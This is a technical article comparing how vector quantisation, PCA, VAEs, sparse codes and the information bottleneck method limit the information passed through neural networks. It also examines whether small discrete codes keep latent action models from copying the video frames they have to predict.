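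In practice, only the computer's precision firmly limits how much information a noiseless number can carry. A 32-bit floating-point number can take at most 2³² values, as Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) point out in *Information Bottleneck*. Its nominal capacity is therefore 32 bits, the same as that of a codebook with about 4.3 billion vectors.

### The same data through both bottlenecks

Suppose each input consists of two independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variances of 16 and 1. One-dimensional PCA keeps the first number exactly and replaces the second with 0, so the average squared error is 1, and extra precision doesn't reduce it.

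Rate-distortion theory gives a lower bound on the error of a code. For each R, it finds the smallest average error of any description that carries at most R bits of mutual information about the input. A VQ code carries at most log2 K bits, so its error can't be below the bound for R = log2 K. For one Gaussian number with variance σ², Cover and Thomas derive the bound

D(R) = σ² × 2^(−2R)

Each bit given to a number cuts that number's error to a quarter. With several independent numbers, it is therefore best to give bits to the number with the largest remaining error until the errors are level. This procedure, known as reverse water-filling, sets a common error level A. A number with variance σ² above A gets ½ log2(σ²/A) bits and has error A, while a number with variance below A gets no bits and has an error equal to its variance.

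With 2 bits, the level in the example is 1. The first number gets ½ log2 16 = 2 bits, the second gets none, and the total error is 1 + 1 = 2. With 4 bits, the level falls to 0.25. The first number gets 3 bits, the second gets 1, and the total error is 0.5.

These figures are ideal, because reaching the bound generally requires coding long blocks of inputs together. A code for single inputs can instead round each number separately. *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion* (Max, 1960) gives the smallest possible error for rounding a Gaussian number of variance 1 to a given number of levels: 0.3634 with two levels, 0.1175 with four and 0.03454 with eight. A grid with eight levels for the first number and two for the second has 16 codes, or 4 bits, and an error of 16 × 0.03454 + 0.3634 = 0.92. A 4-bit code therefore preserves these data slightly better than the real number that PCA transmits, even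 though that number has unlimited precision. The allocation of levels matters, since a four-by-four grid also has 16 codes but an error of 2.00.

| Bits | Lower bound on the error | Best grid | Error of that grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 × 1 | 6.81 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 × 1 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 × 1 | 1.55 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 8 × 2 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 16 × 2 | 0.52 |
| One-dimensional PCA, unlimited bits | | | 1 |

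The comparison depends on how the data are distributed. Suppose each input is one of four equally likely points, (4, 1), (4, −1), (−4, 1) and (−4, −1). The variances are again 16 and 1, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. PCA depends only on variances and correlations, so it keeps the same direction as before and leaves the same error of 1. A codebook of K = 4 vectors, one at each point, has no error and needs only 2 bits. In higher dimensions, PCA can need K − 1 directions to represent K points exactly, while a code needs only log2 K bits.

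When data are spread continuously along a line, PCA can reproduce them exactly with one direction, but any finite codebook leaves some error. For a Gaussian spread with variance 16 along the line, the best 16 codes leave an error of 0.15.

### Why trained VQ models often use few directions

At 2 bits, the ideal description in the Gaussian example ignores the second number, just as PCA does. A limit on bits can therefore also reduce the number of directions used. *Dimensional Collapse in VQVAEs* reports that trained VQ models typically use only 4 to 10 dimensions of a much larger space.

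*Continuous First, Discrete Later* (Zhao, Karagodin et al., 2026) traces much of this to the timing of quantisation. An ordinary autoencoder learns the directions of greatest variance first and weaker ones later. The paper's simplified model of VQ training uses linear layers and Gaussian data, and replaces the codebook with the best possible noisy channel of log2 K bits. This channel transmits only the directions in which the encoder's output varies by more than a threshold, the "water level" of reverse water-filling. As the encoder's output grows along the strong directions, the water level rises. Weak directions that the encoder has barely started to learn fall below it, so the decoder receives nothing about them and the model stops learning them.

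In one simulation, the data had 64 directions with variances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With a 14-bit channel, four dimensions held 99% of the variance of the encoder's output. Reverse water-filling on the data would spread 14 bits over 21 directions. The limit on bits therefore accounts for the narrowing from 64 directions to 21, but not for the further drop to about four.

The remedy is to train the network as an ordinary autoencoder before switching on the quantiser. In VQGAN, an image model, this warm-up raised the number of dimensions from 3–5 to 17–19 for codebooks of 1,024 to 65,536 vectors, and a standard measure of image error fell by 17% to 35%. In the audio model WavTokenizer, the number rose from 4 to 17–19 at two codebook sizes, and a score for speech quality improved by 11% to 14%. The nominal capacity was the same with and without the warm-up, which confirms that log2 K doesn't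 determine the number of dimensions.

Forcing a model to use more dimensions during training can make its results worse, according to *Dimensional Collapse in VQVAEs*. One possible reason is that this uses bits on directions that aren't worth them, whereas the warm-up just lets the encoder learn the useful directions before they have to compete for bits.

### Vector, multi-head and scalar quantisation at equal bits

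The 8 × 2 grid rounds each number separately. This is called scalar quantisation, and FSQ is an example. Multi-head quantisation rounds several numbers at a time, and ordinary VQ rounds the whole vector at once. Any grid can be used as a multi-head codebook, and any multi-head codebook can be used as an ordinary one. So for the same K, VQ with the best possible codebook vectors never has a larger error than the other two.

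How much smaller the error can get depends on the data. Fang and colleagues proved that for the least favourable data in d dimensions, the errors of all three methods shrink in proportion to K^(−2/d), up to a constant factor, so splitting the vector adds little error. If the data occupy a flat space of only e dimensions, the error of VQ shrinks at least as fast as K^(−2/e), but the other two methods may not benefit from the lower dimension.

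Suppose a vector has eight numbers that are always equal, and K = 65,536. Scalar quantisation can give each number four levels, since 4⁸ = 65,536. If the levels are the same for each number, only four of the combinations ever occur, so the code carries at most 2 of the 16 bits available. Splitting the vector into two segments that use the same 256 code vectors gives at most 256 combinations, or 8 bits. An ordinary codebook can put all 65,536 vectors on the line where the data lie. Rotating the data with PCA before scalar quantisation would also avoid this waste, because one number would then contain all the variation and could have all 65,536 levels.

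Fang and colleagues compared quantisation methods on a frozen image encoder. At K = 65,536, the best VQ method had an error of 0.201, the best multi-head method 0.209 and the best scalar method 0.231. VQ also came first at every other capacity tested and on two collections of face photographs. But its lead over multi-head quantisation is small and depends on recent training methods. With older methods at the same K, multi-head quantisation had the lower error, at 0.209 against 0.217 with running averages and 0.233 against 0.422 with the original codebook loss. The gap was larger with the original loss because multi-head quantisation kept 59% of its codebook entries in use, while VQ collapsed. Multi-head quantisation, which splits the vector, is therefore the safer choice for a developer who trains a large codebook with these older methods.

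### Noise and the variational autoencoder

A continuous bottleneck has a limit in bits once noise blurs its numbers. If the sender's number has variance S and the channel adds independent Gaussian noise of variance N, the receiver gets at most

½ log2(1 + S/N) bits

With S = 15 and N = 1, this is 2 bits. As the noise shrinks towards zero, the limit grows without bound.

The variational autoencoder (VAE) builds noise into the bottleneck. For each number in the message, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the decoder receives a random draw from the Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation. With no further constraint, training would shrink s or stretch μ until the noise no longer mattered. The loss therefore includes a penalty, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the encoder's Gaussian and a standard one with mean 0 and variance 1:

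½ (μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

The formula uses natural logarithms, so one unit equals 1.44 bits. The penalty is zero only if μ = 0 and s = 1, and then the draw reveals nothing about the input. Its average over all inputs is at least the mutual information between the input and the message. If μ is Gaussian across inputs with variance 15/16 and s² is always 1/16, the signal is 15 times as strong as the noise, as before, and the average penalty is 1.39 units, again 2 bits.

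The weight of the penalty determines how many bits the VAE uses. *Multi-Rate VAE* (2022) discusses the linear VAE, a simple version that has exact solutions and is closely related to PCA. If the loss is the squared error plus w times the KL divergence, and the data is Gaussian, a direction with variance σ² and error D adds D + (w/2) ln(σ²/D) to the loss. This term is smallest at D = w/2, and the VAE encodes nothing about directions with less variance than that. So w/2 is the water level, and in the Gaussian example a weight of 2 yields 2 bits and a weight of 0.5 yields 4. Finding a good weight usually takes many training runs, but *Multi-Rate VAE* trains one network for a range of weights by rescaling the values in each layer according to the weight.

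Posterior collapse occurs when the KL divergence of a number in the message falls to zero. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs* (2023) calls a model fully collapsed if this happens to every number in the message. Posterior collapse resembles codebook collapse in that part of the bottleneck goes unused. But in a linear VAE, minimizing the loss collapses any direction below the water level, whereas VQ with a good codebook would use all its codes.

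A VAE's limit is also weaker than that of VQ, because it applies only to the average over the training data. An unusual input might produce μ = 10 with s = 1, for a KL divergence of 50 nats, or 72 bits. Nothing in the finished network prevents this, whereas a VQ layer has only K possible outputs for any input. If a developer switches off the noise after training and passes on μ, the bottleneck again consists of noiseless real numbers.

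The two mechanisms are still close enough that one can replace the other. *Training-Free Vector Quantization via Gaussian VAEs* (2025) describes how to convert a trained VAE into a VQ model without further training. The method fills a codebook with random Gaussian vectors and picks the vector nearest to μ. The quantisation error is provably small if log K exceeds the VAE's bits-back coding rate, its average KL divergence. Chorowski and colleagues tried both kinds of bottleneck and a plain narrow layer in the same speech autoencoder.

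### Sparsity

A sparse bottleneck contains many numbers, most of which must be zero. Suppose exactly 8 out of 10,000 can be nonzero. The choice of positions carries up to 91 bits, the same as an unordered set of 8 codes in *Codebook Features*. But the eight numbers also have sizes, which take 256 bits in total at 32 bits each. Most of the nominal capacity is therefore in the sizes, which the sparsity rule doesn't restrict.

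The decoder multiplies each of the eight numbers by its own direction and adds the results. Each input uses only eight directions, as it would with eight-dimensional PCA. But different inputs can use different directions, so the messages together can span thousands of dimensions. If only one number may be nonzero and that number must be 1, the decoder receives one of 10,000 fixed vectors, and the sparse bottleneck becomes VQ.

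Many networks penalize the total size of the numbers instead of fixing how many are nonzero. Like the KL penalty, this limits them only on average. It also requires a fixed scale for the decoder's weights, because otherwise training can lower the penalty by shrinking all the numbers and enlarging the weights, without making anything sparser.

### The information bottleneck method

PCA and reverse water-filling both aim for a small squared error, whatever the message is for. The information bottleneck method, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999, aims to preserve information about a chosen target Y, such as the label of a picture. It looks for the representation Z that minimises

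I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

The first term is the number of bits Z carries about the input. The second is the number of bits Z carries about the target, multiplied by a weight β.

*Information Bottleneck Meets Quantization* (Binucci and Banelli, 2026) summarises the exact solution for a Gaussian input X and target Y. Each direction in the input has a value λ, the share of its variance that remains once the target is known. The direction enters the representation only if β exceeds 1/(1 − λ). A direction with λ = 0.5 enters when β passes 2, and one with λ = 0.9 when β passes 10. An irrelevant direction has λ = 1 and never enters, however large its variance.

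Suppose the target in the Gaussian example depends only on the second number. One-dimensional PCA discards that number. A 2-bit code trained to reconstruct the input would preserve little of it, because the code would use almost all its capacity for the first number. If the loss instead measured how well the decoder predicts the target, the code would use its 2 bits for the second number.

The information bottleneck method penalizes each bit but sets no maximum, so if an input contains many relevant bits, the representation grows to include them. A codebook with K entries sets a hard limit of log2 K bits, with no penalty for using bits within that limit. A variant called the deterministic information bottleneck replaces I(X;Z) with the entropy H(Z). For an ordinary VQ layer, I(X;Z) and H(Z) are equal.

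Binucci and Banelli added a hard cap to the method by dividing a fixed number of bits among a set of Gaussian features. They treated the quantisation error as noise, which shrinks to a quarter with each extra bit, as in Cover and Thomas's formula. Features that contributed little got no bits. With the budget fixed, maximising the information about the target worked better than optimising the original trade-off. This makes sense because the penalty on I(X;Z) discourages the use of bits that are already available.

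### Measuring information in continuous networks

The information bottleneck method also led to a dispute about what ordinary networks do during training, which centred on the difficulty of measuring mutual information. If a noiseless layer has a continuous output T, we can measure its entropy by dividing the range of T into small cells and recording which cell each output falls in. Halving the cell width adds about one bit per dimension, so the entropy grows without limit as the cells shrink. Because the input X fully determines the cell, the mutual information between X and the cell equals this entropy, and the mutual information between X and T is therefore infinite.

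With a finite dataset, the mutual information is finite but useless. If there are 4,096 different inputs and the layer gives each one a different output, the mutual information is log2 4,096 = 12 bits. Lorenzen and colleagues explain that this is almost certain to happen in any layer with random initial weights and invertible activation functions (the functions applied to each neuron's output), so the result is 12 bits whether or not the network has learned anything.

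Researchers therefore sorted the outputs into bins. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used 30 bins and reported that networks first fit the data and then compress it, meaning that I(X;T) falls later in training. Their network used the tanh activation, which squashes values to between −1 and 1. In 2018 Andrew Saxe and colleagues used 100 bins with ReLU, which only sets negative values to zero, and found no compression, and each group questioned the other's measurements.

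Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks in which each neuron could take only 256 values, or 8 bits, so they could calculate the mutual information exactly by counting outputs instead of estimating it. They used the same task, with 4,096 binary inputs, and averaged over 50 runs. The output layer showed compression with both tanh and ReLU. The last hidden layer also showed it with tanh, but no hidden layer did with ReLU. The disagreement was therefore partly about real differences between networks. Binning can still give impossible results, though. With 30 bins, later layers of the ReLU network appeared to hold more information about the label than earlier ones, which violates the data processing inequality.

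The network lost hardly any information between layers at 32 bits per neuron. It lost more at 4 bits, but it also fitted the data less well.

In a second experiment, on MNIST pictures of handwritten digits, a network whose hidden layers narrowed from 16 neurons to 8, 4 and 2 showed some compression and reached about 90% accuracy. Networks with wider layers exceeded 95%, but their hidden layers lost almost no information even at 8 bits per neuron, so the measurements could not be used to tell what the networks had learned. Even the two-neuron layer could carry a lot of information, since two 8-bit neurons have 65,536 joint states, nearly one for each of the 70,000 pictures.

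### Counting bits in PCA-VAE

A claim that a continuous bottleneck needs fewer bits than VQ depends on how one counts the bits in a real number. *PCA-VAE*, from February 2026, makes such a claim. The model replaces the VQ layer of an image autoencoder with a PCA layer. Oja's rule, which does not use the loss, turns the layer's directions slightly with each batch of images, towards those along which the encoder's outputs vary most. Lu, Koyun and colleagues report that the model reconstructs photographs of celebrities' faces better than VQ does, using 10 to 100 times fewer bits.

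Some advantages of the design are clear. It has no codebook that could collapse, and it needs no straight-through estimator. The directions are also ordered by variance, and in a version with one vector per picture, the first few have recognisable effects. The first changes the lighting, and the second turns the head.

The claim about bits doesn't hold up. Lu, Koyun and colleagues count 32 bits for each number that the PCA layer passes on and log2 K bits for each VQ code, which is a reasonable way to measure storage. The VQ models in their comparison divide a picture into a 16 × 16 grid and have 8,912 codebook entries. The PCA layer keeps some or all of 256 possible components at each position of its grid. Their formula then gives these totals:

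| Representation of one picture | Bits |
|---|---|
| VQ, 16 × 16 grid | 3,359 |
| PCA, 8 × 8 grid, 1 component | 2,048 |
| PCA, 8 × 8 grid, 13 components (5%) | 26,624 |
| PCA, 16 × 16 grid, 13 components (5%) | 106,496 |
| PCA, 16 × 16 grid, all 256 components | 2,097,152 |
| The original picture, 256 × 256 pixels | 1,572,864 |

The main quality comparison uses the model with a 16 × 16 grid and all 256 components. This model needs over 600 times as many bits as the VQ models, and more bits than the uncompressed picture. Because it keeps all the components, its PCA layer returns its input unchanged and isn't a bottleneck. Its better reconstructions therefore show only that an autoencoder does well without a bottleneck.

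Lu, Koyun and colleagues also write that the 8 × 8 version matches the best VQ model on two measures of quality with 10 to 30 times fewer bits, but that saving is impossible by their own formula. The smallest 8 × 8 version, with one component, uses only 1.6 times fewer bits than VQ, and with two components it uses more bits than VQ. To use ten times fewer, it would have to fit the whole picture into 335 bits, enough for ten 32-bit numbers.

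Counting 32 bits per number probably overstates what PCA needs, since the decoder may not need that much precision. If 13 components on the 8 × 8 grid were enough to match VQ, rounding each number to 4 bits would bring the total to 3,328 bits, about the same as VQ. To use a tenth as many bits as VQ, PCA would have to average 0.4 bits per number. But rounding would turn the PCA layer into a form of scalar quantisation, which Lu, Koyun and colleagues didn't test. Fang and colleagues argue that a fair comparison of quantisers needs the same encoder outputs and the same number of bits, and the comparison in *PCA-VAE* has neither.

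## Three views of what the limit is good for

A limit of log2 K bits caps how much information a message can carry but doesn't determine which information the network encodes. Researchers disagree about whether and why the limit helps. Some expect a network with few bits to use them for the factors that matter most. Others reply that it uses them for whatever lowers the training loss, which may be noise, and that a codebook is too rigid for complicated data. A third group thinks discrete codes help for reasons that have little to do with the number of bits.

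### Few bits go to shared factors

Chorowski and colleagues describe two opposing forces in an autoencoder. The reconstruction loss favours passing on everything about the input, and the bottleneck forces the encoder to leave something out. Without a bottleneck, the network can reach a low loss by passing the input straight through, learning nothing about its structure. They write that their speech model tends to copy future audio samples exactly when it has no bottleneck.

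Van den Oord and colleagues point out that important features usually span many dimensions of the data. An object covers many pixels and a phoneme lasts for many audio samples, while noise and imperceptible details are often local. A bit that encodes a feature spanning many dimensions therefore improves the reconstruction in many places.

Suppose a video shows a robot's gripper, which is equally likely to move left or right between two frames. Moving left makes 100 pixels one unit brighter, and moving right makes them one unit darker. Every pixel also flickers, randomly brightening or darkening by one unit. A bit that gives the gripper's direction lowers the total squared error by 100, whereas a bit that gives one pixel's flicker lowers it by 1, so the best one-bit code gives the gripper's direction.

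Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, apply this reasoning to videos with no record of the player's actions. Their latent action model has two parts. An inverse model receives the frames before and after an action and outputs a code, the latent action. A forward model receives the earlier frames and the code, and predicts the later frame. Without a limit, the inverse model could put the whole later frame into the code for the forward model to copy. A tight enough limit prevents this. The forward model already has the earlier frames, so the code only needs to describe what changed. In a game without randomness, the player's action determines the change, so the code can just identify the action. If the game has eight possible moves, 3 bits are enough for a perfect prediction.

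This argument has a gap, because the bit limit doesn't force a code to mean the same thing everywhere. Code 5 could stand for "left" in one room of the game and "jump" in another. The forward model's input shows which room it is, so predictions would be just as good with the same number of bits. Schmidt and Jiang recognise the problem and apply VQ partly to solve it, since a small set of codes has to be reused across many situations. But reuse doesn't guarantee that a code keeps its meaning, so the argument also assumes that neural networks tend to learn simple rules rather than complicated ones. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) include this "simplicity bias" when they restate the case for latent actions in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*.

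Schmidt and Jiang also want a code larger than the smallest possible one. They criticise earlier methods that allowed only a few discrete actions. In complex games, or games that hide part of the scene, they want the code to have room for other information that helps predict the next frame.

*Discrete-Valued Neural Communication* (Liu, Lamb and colleagues, 2021) extends the case for scarcity to networks made of modules that exchange messages. Each module has to learn what the others' messages mean. A small set of symbols leaves less to learn, and each symbol recurs in many situations. A module that has already met every symbol should cope better with new combinations of them, much as a reader can understand a new sentence made of familiar words. Liu and colleagues also hope this makes it easier to swap one module for another when a new situation needs a different combination of modules.

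### The bits that lower the loss may be irrelevant

Suppose a train passes behind the robot in the gripper example. The train's direction changes 1,000 pixels by one unit, while the gripper's direction still changes only 100. The one-bit code with the lowest loss now describes the train's direction, so it is useless for controlling the robot.

Nikulin and colleagues call such things distractors, for example people moving in the background or a shaking camera. They argue that a bottleneck may even favour distractors, because background motion can explain the change between frames more easily than the action does, and the inverse model's training signal doesn't distinguish the two. They therefore advise against quantisation for real-world video. They also saw no sign of the copying that quantisation is supposed to prevent, and think it unlikely when frames have many dimensions.

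Nikulin and colleagues' remedy starts with a much larger code. They argue that without guidance, the best one can hope for is a code that describes everything that changed, since such a code necessarily includes the action. In the example, 2 bits are enough to describe both the train and the gripper, and a simple readout can then pick out the gripper. They also stop training the model to reconstruct every pixel, and they use a small number of real action labels while it learns the codes. Like the target Y in the information bottleneck method, these labels make the loss depend on whether the code keeps the relevant information.

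Yoshimoto, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FlexLAM*, point out that any extra variation in a large code makes it harder to match codes to real actions later, when labelled examples may be few or cover a narrow range of situations. A very small code, however, can lose cues that this matching needs. They propose codes of variable length. Training cuts the codes short at random, so the first part has to be useful by itself and later parts add detail. This avoids a fixed compromise on size, but the loss still determines what comes first, so the first bit in the example would probably still describe the train.

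Some researchers accept both the danger of copying and the problem of distractors. *Flowing With Purpose* (2026) says a bottleneck is essential to keep the encoder from memorising the target frame, and its model uses a discrete one. But it acknowledges that latent action models in practice capture everything that moves, including the camera and the background. *From Video to Control* (Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning from video, warns that the codes may mix changes the robot can control with changes it can't.

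Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, agree that latent actions need a limit, since otherwise they might contain the whole next frame, but they object to using a codebook to set it. They train on ordinary online videos, which contain common camera and hand movements but also many rarer events, such as cars entering the frame, people dancing and fingers forming guitar chords. Suppose a movement has ten independent aspects with four possible settings each. Describing it takes 20 bits, so a single codebook would need about a million vectors. With a continuous code, a developer can raise the capacity by lowering the penalty that enforces noise or sparsity. Garrido and colleagues judge a method by whether its capacity can be adjusted in this way. They don't simply seek the lowest prediction error, because later tasks also need latent actions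 that are easy to identify.

This argument is a stronger objection to a single codebook than to discrete codes in general, because ten codes with four options each also carry 20 bits.

*The Compression Gap* (2026) makes a related argument about robots that act on what a camera shows. If a codebook is the narrowest point between the camera and the robot's action, a better vision encoder brings almost no gain, while in a continuous design the improvement carries through to the action. But the codebook is not the narrowest point if a weak encoder often leads to the wrong code. The codes then carry less than log2 K bits about the scene, and a better encoder would still help.

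The preference for codebooks may be partly historical. According to *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (2026), the design came from simple pixel-based games, where the real actions are a short list of discrete choices. Robot arms move continuously, and recent work on them has increasingly used the continuous codes of a VAE, which allow smoother transitions. *DiLA* (2026) also suggests that other bottleneck designs are often too restrictive for fine-grained actions.

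### Gains from other effects of discreteness

Discrete codes could also help for reasons that don't depend on the limit on bits. Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Many such agents use a world model, a network that predicts how their surroundings will change, to plan or practise without acting.

In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) replaced the Gaussian codes in a world model with discrete ones, and their agent played most of the games better. They write that they don't know why, but offer four hypotheses. Discrete codes might be better at representing several possible futures, their sparsity might help generalisation, they might be easier to train, or they might suit abrupt events such as entering a new room. None of these hypotheses involves a limit on bits.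 The code for each frame has 32 variables with 32 possible values each, so it can carry up to 160 bits.

The hypothesis about several futures depends on turning prediction into classification. Suppose a door is equally likely to open or stay shut, and a continuous code represents the outcomes as 1 and −1. A network that minimises squared error predicts 0, which corresponds to a half-open door and never occurs. A network that predicts a discrete code gives each outcome a probability of one half, so a random draw produces one of the two real outcomes.

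Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control*, tested this idea on simulated robots. Their FSQ code has 512 parts with 15 possible values each, for a nominal capacity of about 2,000 bits. The state of one robot, a humanoid, is described by 67 numbers, which take 2,144 bits at 32 bits each, so a shortage of bits can hardly explain the benefit in that case. Making the code discrete helped by itself, and drawing codes at random during training helped further. Using the classification loss without random draws did not bring that further gain.

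Another possible benefit is error correction. A world model uses each prediction as the input to the next, so small errors add up. Suppose the valid states are whole numbers and every step adds an error of 0.2. After ten steps, a continuous prediction is off by 2, whereas rounding after each step removes the error. If a step adds an error of 0.6, however, rounding gives the wrong number, and every later prediction builds on it.

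*Discrete JEPA* (2025) credits discrete codes with eliminating compounding errors, but the error of 0.6 shows that this claim is too strong. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) makes the more careful claim that replacing each predicted state with the nearest one in a pool of real states keeps short sequences of predictions accurate, but that a wrong choice carries over to the next step. Error correction also can't explain how well the model of Scannell and colleagues plans, because that model passes on a weighted average of the codes during planning, and the average need not be a valid code.

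The most direct evidence that the form of a code matters comes from *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Meyer, White and Machado, 2023). They gave world models the codes of the same VQ-VAE either as codebook vectors or as one-hot vectors, which are all zeros except for a single 1 at the code's position. Both forms are discrete and carry the same information, but the one-hot form led to much more accurate predictions. Meyer and colleagues attribute this to its being sparse and binary. The two models also had different training losses, but changing the one-hot model's loss made little difference.

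Both models had the same limit on bits, so the comparison can't show that such a limit is useless. Meyer and colleagues also didn't separate the effect of sparsity from that of using only zeros and ones, and their test environments were grid worlds, which are already discrete. In a further comparison, the advantage of one-hot codes over continuous ones disappeared once the world model was large enough. This suggests that one-hot codes make the environment easier to model with limited resources, but don't make anything possible that can't be done with continuous codes.

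Scannell and colleagues prefer codebook vectors to one-hot vectors. Any two one-hot vectors are equally far apart, so they can't represent "medium" as lying between "slow" and "fast". Training failed when the part of their model that predicts the next state used one-hot vectors. The disagreement may come from differences between the tasks, since the order of values matters more for a moving robot than for an agent that picks up a key in a grid world.

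The modular networks of Liu and colleagues may benefit from sharing a codebook as well as from the limit on bits. If every module had its own codebook of K vectors, each message could carry just as many bits, but the modules would no longer have a common set of symbols. Liu and colleagues also argue that a code removes small differences within a category. Two modules can then represent cats differently and still exchange the same symbol for "cat".

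### Where the views part

The case for scarcity assumes that networks would copy their target without a constraint on the code. Chorowski and colleagues report such copying in speech, while Nikulin and colleagues found no sign of it in video. Even where copying might occur, a codebook may not be the best way to prevent it, since noise and sparsity also limit how much information a code can carry.

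A second dispute is about which information a small code keeps. If the action causes most of the change between two frames, the code should describe the action under either account. The predictions differ when something irrelevant, such as the passing train, changes more of the picture than the action does. Speech can provide a similar test, because a small code might keep the words and drop the speaker's voice, or keep some of both.

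Researchers also disagree about whether fewer bits improve generalisation, meaning performance on data outside the training set. If they do, generalisation should improve as K falls, until the code becomes too small for the task. If the benefit comes from the form of the code instead, changing that form should change the results even when the number of bits stays the same. Changing K alone can't distinguish these explanations, because a smaller codebook can also have more widely spaced vectors, which allows it to correct larger errors.

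Finally, the views differ in what information they imply a model will discard. Supporters of scarcity hope that a small code discards mostly noise, while critics expect it to discard fine movements and rare events as well. Rare events add little to the average loss, so a model could stop representing them with little visible effect on training. Those who credit the form of the code can keep much of this information by using more codes, since their argument doesn't require bits to be scarce.

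## Whether a small code stops a network from copying its target

A latent action model can reach a perfect training loss by copying the frame it has to predict, so it is a good test of whether a limit on bits prevents copying. Researchers who looked for a copied frame haven't found one, even in models without a codebook. But a codebook doesn't keep every detail of the later frame out of the code, since one model's quantised codes still carried the appearance of the robot in that frame.

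### The shortcut in a latent action model

The inverse model turns two successive video frames, o and o′, into a code z, and the forward model uses o and z to output ô′, its prediction of o′. Schmidt and Jiang train the two models together to minimise the squared error

‖ô′ − o′‖²

This error falls to zero if the inverse model sets z = o′ and the forward model ignores o and outputs z. The resulting code is useless for control, because the move "left" would get a different code in every scene, and anyone using the code as a command would first need a picture of the result.

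In a game without randomness, a code that identifies only the player's move also brings the error to zero, with far fewer bits. Identifying one of 16 moves takes 4 bits. A colour frame of 64 by 64 pixels, the size in Schmidt and Jiang's experiments, takes 64 × 64 × 3 × 8 = 98,304 bits to store. In principle, any limit between these two figures lets the code hold the move but not the raw frame.

### Early evidence from LAPO and Genie

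Schmidt and Jiang introduced LAPO (Latent Action Policies) in 2023 and tested it on the 16 games of the Procgen benchmark, which generates levels at random. They used about 8 million frames of expert play without the recorded actions. After training the latent action model, they used the inverse model to label every pair of frames with a code. They then trained a policy (a network that chooses what to do) to predict the code from the current frame alone. Finally, the policy learned to turn codes into real button presses by practising in the game.

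After 4 million frames of practice, the policies matched the experts on average, while agents trained from scratch reached 44% of expert performance. Even without practice, the policies needed fewer than 256 examples with recorded actions to match the agents trained from scratch.

LAPO splits a code of 128 numbers into eight segments and quantises each one with a codebook of 64 vectors. The nominal capacity is 8 × log2 64 = 48 bits, which is 1/2,048 of the size of a raw frame but 12 times the 4 bits needed to identify one of 16 moves. In some games, the screen shows only the part of the level around the player, so each step brings new scenery into view. The code has to use the extra capacity to describe that scenery for the prediction to be right. In those games, the codes for a single action were more scattered.

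A limit of 48 bits doesn't rule out every form of copying. Numbering all 8 million training frames takes only 23 bits, so the inverse model could send each frame's number and the forward model could look the frame up. But the forward model is too small to store the frames. It has about 8 million parameters, or some 256 million bits at 32 bits each, while the raw frames take almost 800 billion. Copying is therefore limited by both the codebook and the size of the forward model.

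When Schmidt and Jiang removed vector quantisation (VQ), the policies got worse, although the forward model's prediction error was much lower. They conclude that VQ makes the code more useful by restricting the information in it. The lower error shows that more information got through, but not that the model was copying. The unquantised codes still formed clusters that matched the real actions, and there would be no reason for codes that merely copied the frame to group this way. Each action had several clusters, for example four in the game BigFish, probably because the same move has different effects in different places. VQ may have helped by merging these clusters, as its designers also intended, rather than by preventing a copy.

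*Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) used a much smaller codebook in a much larger model. The system has 11 billion parameters, was trained on unlabelled internet videos, and turns a photograph or sketch into a world that a user can play in. It has only eight latent actions, or 3 bits per step, and the user picks one at each frame. The latent action therefore can't distinguish between more than eight continuations of a scene. The system's success shows that 3 bits can be enough for usable controls, but it doesn't show that a larger codebook would have led to copying.

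Developers still cite the risk of copying as a reason to quantise. In *Videos are Sample-Efficient Supervisions*, Liu, Li and Zhao (2025) predict features of the next frame instead of its pixels, and apply VQ to stop the inverse model from copying those features into the code. Their agents reached 79% of expert performance on Procgen after only 100,000 steps in each game. However, their main ablation study removes other components one at a time but not the quantiser, so it doesn't show whether the quantiser was needed. Other systems use discrete codes for unrelated reasons. For example, the robot policy in *Flowing With Purpose* predicts a code and uses it to choose one of several learned starting points for generating a movement.

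### What a linear model keeps

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, replaced both networks with matrices, which makes it possible to calculate what the code will contain. They treat each frame as a vector and assume

o′ = o + q + ε

where q is the change caused by the action and ε is all other change, such as a car driving past. The inverse model outputs z = Co + Do′, and the forward model outputs ô′ = Ao + Bz. Training adjusts the four matrices A, B, C and D, and z has far fewer numbers than a frame. Substituting these formulas gives the prediction error

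ô′ − o′ = (A + BC + BD − I) o + (BD − I)(q + ε)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. If the change q + ε is uncorrelated with the earlier frame, the average squared error is the sum of the averages for the two parts. Training can remove the part that contains o by setting A = I − BC − BD, whatever B and D are. It then only has to minimise the average of

‖(BD − I)(q + ε)‖²

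D reduces the total change to the few numbers in z, and B expands them again. This is a linear autoencoder for the change between frames, so its best solution is PCA.

This loss does not distinguish q from ε. In the earlier example, the gripper changes 100 pixels and the passing train changes 1,000, so the variance is 100 along the gripper's direction of change and 1,000 along the train's. A code of one number therefore describes the train, and a second number is needed to describe the gripper as well. If only the action changes the frame, and the code has at least as many numbers as the action, the code captures the action completely even though training never uses action labels.

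Predictable behaviour makes the problem worse. If the player always moves left in a certain place, the forward model can infer part of q from o, so training puts less pressure on the code to carry that part. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend recording players who act more randomly.

The linear model has more than one best solution. Its code can be D(o′ − o), a summary of the change between frames, or Do′, a summary of the later frame. With Do′, the matrix A subtracts the matching part of the earlier frame, so the prediction is the same. Limiting the number of dimensions therefore doesn't favor a description of the change over a partial copy. Zhang and colleagues remove this ambiguity by training on altered versions of the frames, which leads to A = I and leaves only the summary of the change.

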